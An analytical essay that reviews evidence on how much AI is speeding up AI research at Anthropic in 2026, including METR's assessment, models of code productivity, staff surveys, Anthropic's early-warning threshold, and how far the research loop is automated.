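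Kurzweil expected the software for human-level intelligence around 2030, mainly from copying the brain. He called it conservative to expect detailed models of the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years, by 2031. Brain research is far behind that schedule. In 2024 scientists published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with some 86 billion in a human brain. AI has instead advanced by training large networks on huge amounts of text and other data, so human-level software may still arrive around the date Kurzweil predicted, but by a different method. It's also too early to judge his prediction that machine intelligence would dominate biological intelligence by 2040 or 2050.

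Kurzweil's claim that software productivity doubled about every six years is hard to check, because there is no agreed way to measure it. As evidence, he said that three or four people could do in a few months what 25 years earlier had taken a dozen people a year or more. That is a drop from at least 12 person-years to about one, or a doubling of productivity every seven years, which roughly fits his claim. At his six-year rate, an eightfold rise would take 18 years. Anthropic reports that its staff now produce eight times as much code per person as they did between 2021 and 2024, which would make his forecast look far too cautious if lines of code were a fair measure of productivity.

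### What METR measured

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses data that outsiders rarely see. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of the data, which also includes test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

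The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the index rose after October 2025 with how fast it had risen since March 2024.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed of progress, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
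| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the old pace, doing in one year what would previously have taken nearly two. The main reason for doubt is the figure of 1.4, for which METR gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, in which case part of the later rise isn't real, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

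The acceleration is also harder to see from outside. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at released models could argue that Anthropic made one jump, with its Mythos models, and otherwise kept to its old pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. An earlier estimate of about 1.7, from the documentation for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, rose to 1.9 when METR included more recent internal models, which customers can't test.

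All these figures are for well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely progress on them matches progress on messier work. Models also get nearly everything right on many of the tests, so the index depends on a few remaining questions, some of which may be faulty.

Readers can't check the central conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company told METR it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could only list the kinds of evidence it had seen, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

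METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had redacted the evidence. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. But METR acknowledges that companies could deny it access in future if it criticises redactions. Partway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. The assessment is much better evidence than a company's word, but readers still have to take a good deal on trust.

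### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help accounts for most of it, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably played a part in late 2025. On the simplest reading of the 80% figure, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 added to the old rate of progress, and without it Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times that rate.

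New techniques can speed up progress without help from AI. Epoch AI, the research institute that created the original index, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined. It attributed this mainly to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of these in September 2024, so METR's baseline includes some of their effect. The pace that Anthropic doubled was therefore probably quite fast already.

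Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. Training compute is what goes into the finished models, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If AI gives them more ideas that are ready to test, the company has a strong incentive to provide more chips for testing. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

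$$L^{0.55} \times K^{0.45},$$

where $L$ is research labour, by people or AI, and $K$ is the computing power available for research. If AI doubles the effective labour and Anthropic doubles the chips as well, progress becomes twice as fast. With only the extra labour it would be 1.46 times as fast, and with only the extra chips 1.37 times. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once he includes the extra chips.

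Tadepalli's result assumes that Anthropic expanded its research computing in step with the help it got from AI. Even if it did, how much credit goes to AI and how much to the extra chips is partly a matter of definition, since on his account Anthropic provided the chips because AI had made them more useful. The distinction matters more for policy. Tadepalli concludes that his result favours regulations that restrict computing power for research, because a loop that needs ever more chips will slow down without them.

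### Eight times the code

Claude now writes 90% of its own code, according to *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (Ducellier, 2026), an article about Anthropic's stock-market filing. Anthropic had earlier reported an eightfold rise in code per person for the second quarter of 2026, up from 2.5 times at the end of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

Researchers also read, think, argue about results and wait for experiments to finish. If half the work on a project is not coding and takes as long as before, then making the coding $g$ times as fast speeds up the project by

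$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/g}.$$

If coding takes half of a project's time and the other work doesn't speed up, coding twice as fast makes the project 1.33 times as fast, and coding eight times as fast makes it 1.78 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the project's speed.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, pointed out that this picture can't be quite right for Anthropic. If every piece of research needed a fixed amount of code, researchers who could at most double their research output could also at most double their code. Anthropic's researchers produced eight times as much code, so they must be using more of it for each piece of research. If they spend their time sensibly, the extra code is worth something, but less per line than the code they wrote before.

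Kwa's simplest model treats research as the product of code and everything else, each raised to a power. If code output rises by a factor $M$, and researchers used to spend a share $\beta$ of their time coding, research per person rises by a factor of

$$U = M^{\beta}.$$

With $M = 8$ and $\beta = 0.5$, that is about 2.83. Kwa then varied the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how easily extra code can make up for a lack of other work.

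| Elasticity | Coding must be this many times as fast | Time researchers now spend coding | Research per person rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% | 2.56-fold |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75-fold |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83-fold |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91-fold |

The last column hardly changes because every row has to match the same observed eightfold rise in code. When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less of their time coding, so only an enormous increase in coding speed could produce eight times the code. When code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, and a smaller increase is enough. The top row is implausible, since Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than 3.5% of their time coding. A record of how they spend their time would narrow the range further.

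The result depends much more on whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code, and allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also write longer programs to do the same thing. Data from a METR trial in early 2025 suggested about 1.83 times as many lines, though with a wide margin of error. If that applied at Anthropic, the eightfold rise would shrink to 4.4-fold, and research per person would have roughly doubled. Researchers also use AI to make things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks, and some may write code with AI because it is fun.

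However, Kwa assumed that AI helps only with code. If it also made the other half of the work 1.3 times as fast, his estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. He considers about 2.5 a reasonable central estimate for coding agents alone. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

AI progress also speeds up by less than the increase in research per person, because experiments need chips. By Greenblatt's formula, a 2.5-fold increase in labour makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the pace requires a 3.5-fold increase. Kwa guessed in July that Anthropic could reach that point within a year or so. By November, METR's best estimate was that the pace had already doubled, though not all of that was due to AI.

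### Asking the people who do the work

Anthropic has also surveyed its staff, whose median estimate in March 2026 was that AI multiplied their output by four. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that an internal survey cited in it provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small, the answer choices were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

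METR agreed with the report that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but mainly because of evidence that emerged after the report. It also criticised the report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. METR's November assessment describes something close to such a speed-up.

The best reason to distrust self-reports comes from METR's 2025 randomised trial, in which experienced open-source developers worked on tasks randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. They thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower, so tasks done with AI took about 1.5 times as long as they believed. Dividing the Anthropic survey's figure of four by 1.5 gives about 2.7, close to Kwa's estimate. This may be a coincidence, because the developers in the trial used much weaker models and had less practice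 with them.

The trial's result soon became a poor guide to current tools. METR continued the research with later tools, but by February 2026 it had found that developers were choosing their tasks more selectively (METR, 2026). Between 30% and 50% of them said they had withheld some tasks from the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI probably helped most with those tasks, so METR considered its new estimate of the benefit a likely lower bound. It also lacked data on the keenest users of AI.

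Randomised trials get harder to run as AI improves, because they need some people to work without it, and fewer will agree to as it becomes more useful. Trials could instead randomise people between this year's model and last year's, so that nobody has to give up AI altogether. This would also come closer to measuring how much a better model speeds up work on the next one, which is central to the theory of recursive self-improvement.

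### Working backwards from progress

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the help from AI in another way, starting from the measured acceleration and inferring how much faster researchers must be working to produce it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Progress comes from training compute as well as from better software. Suppose software normally supplies a share $s$ of the growth in capability. If the contribution of training compute doesn't change, total progress doubles only when software progress becomes

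$$\frac{1+s}{s}$$

times as fast. That is 3 times if software supplies half of the growth, and 2.5 times if it supplies two-thirds. Cotra's own range was about 2.5 to 3, which she widened to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration is uncertain.

Software progress depends on computing power for experiments as well as research labour, because ideas need testing. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the increase in software progress, so making progress two to three times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough figure for the present is 10, by which she means that each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day. This is more than the output of a team of ten, since ten people get in one another's way.

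| Estimate | When | How many times as fast researchers work |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa, for coding agents only | Second quarter of 2026 | About 2.5 |
| Median answer in Anthropic's staff survey | March 2026 | 4 |
| Cotra | Autumn 2026 | About 10 |
| Informal reports from Anthropic staff | Autumn 2026 | About 12 |

The models improved between the spring and the autumn, but that probably doesn't explain a fourfold gap between Kwa and Cotra. Cotra's method credits AI with whatever growth training compute can't explain. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic also expanded its computing power for experiments, less of that growth came from labour. Cotra's figure would also be lower if software normally supplies a larger share of the growth than she assumed. If that share is 80%, for example, software progress has to become only 2.25 times as fast, and labour about 5 times as fast. Cotra notes that her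 figure matches what staff told her surprisingly well, but the trial is a reason not to give that match much weight. A figure between 3 and 10 fits most of the evidence.

Cotra considers METR's assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks. An intelligence explosion also requires a series of speedups, and a single one measured over twelve months can't show whether the next will be larger or smaller.

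Experts have not been good at predicting how much AI would speed up its own development. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, Katja Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about the argument that AI, once it did nearly all research and development, could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Just over half gave the argument at least an even chance of being broadly right. The survey predates the wide use of coding agents, so it mainly shows how divided the field was. More recently, Mowshowitz points out that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt, who has studied the question as closely as anyone outside the laboratories, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

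### A threshold met on expectations

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. According to Cotra, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

Anthropic's position on how much AI speeds up its research changed quickly. In April 2026, in the documentation for its Mythos Preview model, it described the acceleration as "well short" of a sustained doubling caused by AI. In its public risk report in August, it said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which METR was able to read, was less definite. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was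 more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That criticism is fair, because nobody can measure the acceleration accurately enough to tell 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold.

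At the start of November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that a day earlier the company had published documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 saying it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". He thinks both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is going.

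An early-warning threshold can reasonably include expectations, because safety measures take time to prepare and a company that waits for proof may be too late. But this makes the announcement weak evidence of what AI has already done. METR's measurements, despite their gaps, are better evidence. A company about to sell shares also has mixed motives, because fast progress attracts investors but may worry regulators.

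### Automation and recursion

Programmers have used software to write software since the first compilers in the 1950s, and engineers have long used computers to design chips for faster computers. Neither process ran out of control, because people still did most of the difficult work and each improvement helped only modestly with the next.

Anthropic's records show recursive self-improvement in the broad sense. Better models have helped produce better models, and the pace has risen, but people still direct the work. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though some of Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

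The "self" in self-improvement is also unclear. Anthropic trains each new Claude model using code that older models wrote, ideas that came mostly from people, and chips from other companies. At present, then, the company improves itself, rather than the model. Lanier would probably accept that description, since he regards AI as a form of collaboration between people. The description will become less accurate as people do less of the work.

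| Link in the loop | Who does it now | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Mostly AI | Claude writes 90% of its own code |
| Other engineering work, such as running experiments | AI does a growing share | Anthropic said in April that the acceleration was concentrated in engineering |
| Deciding which ideas are worth testing | Mostly people | In April Anthropic saw much less acceleration in research judgement |
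| The most important parts of training a model | People, with help from AI | METR found no highly significant contributions by AI on its own |
| Approving training runs and releases | People | These remain the company's decisions |
| Making chips and supplying power | People, factories and power stations | Anthropic depends on other companies for both |

People still do some of these steps because AI isn't yet good enough to take them over. The clearest example is research judgement, where AI could improve quickly. Mowshowitz quotes the researcher Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. Extending a short trend by another year is risky, but forecasters who expected slower progress have recently been less accurate.

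People keep the approval of training runs and releases for themselves by choice. An AI system could already answer if asked whether to start the next training run. Better models won't by themselves remove people from the decision, but they will make it harder for people to judge what they are approving and increase what they lose by delaying. Factories and power stations should take longer to automate than research, because somebody has to build the machines that would run them.
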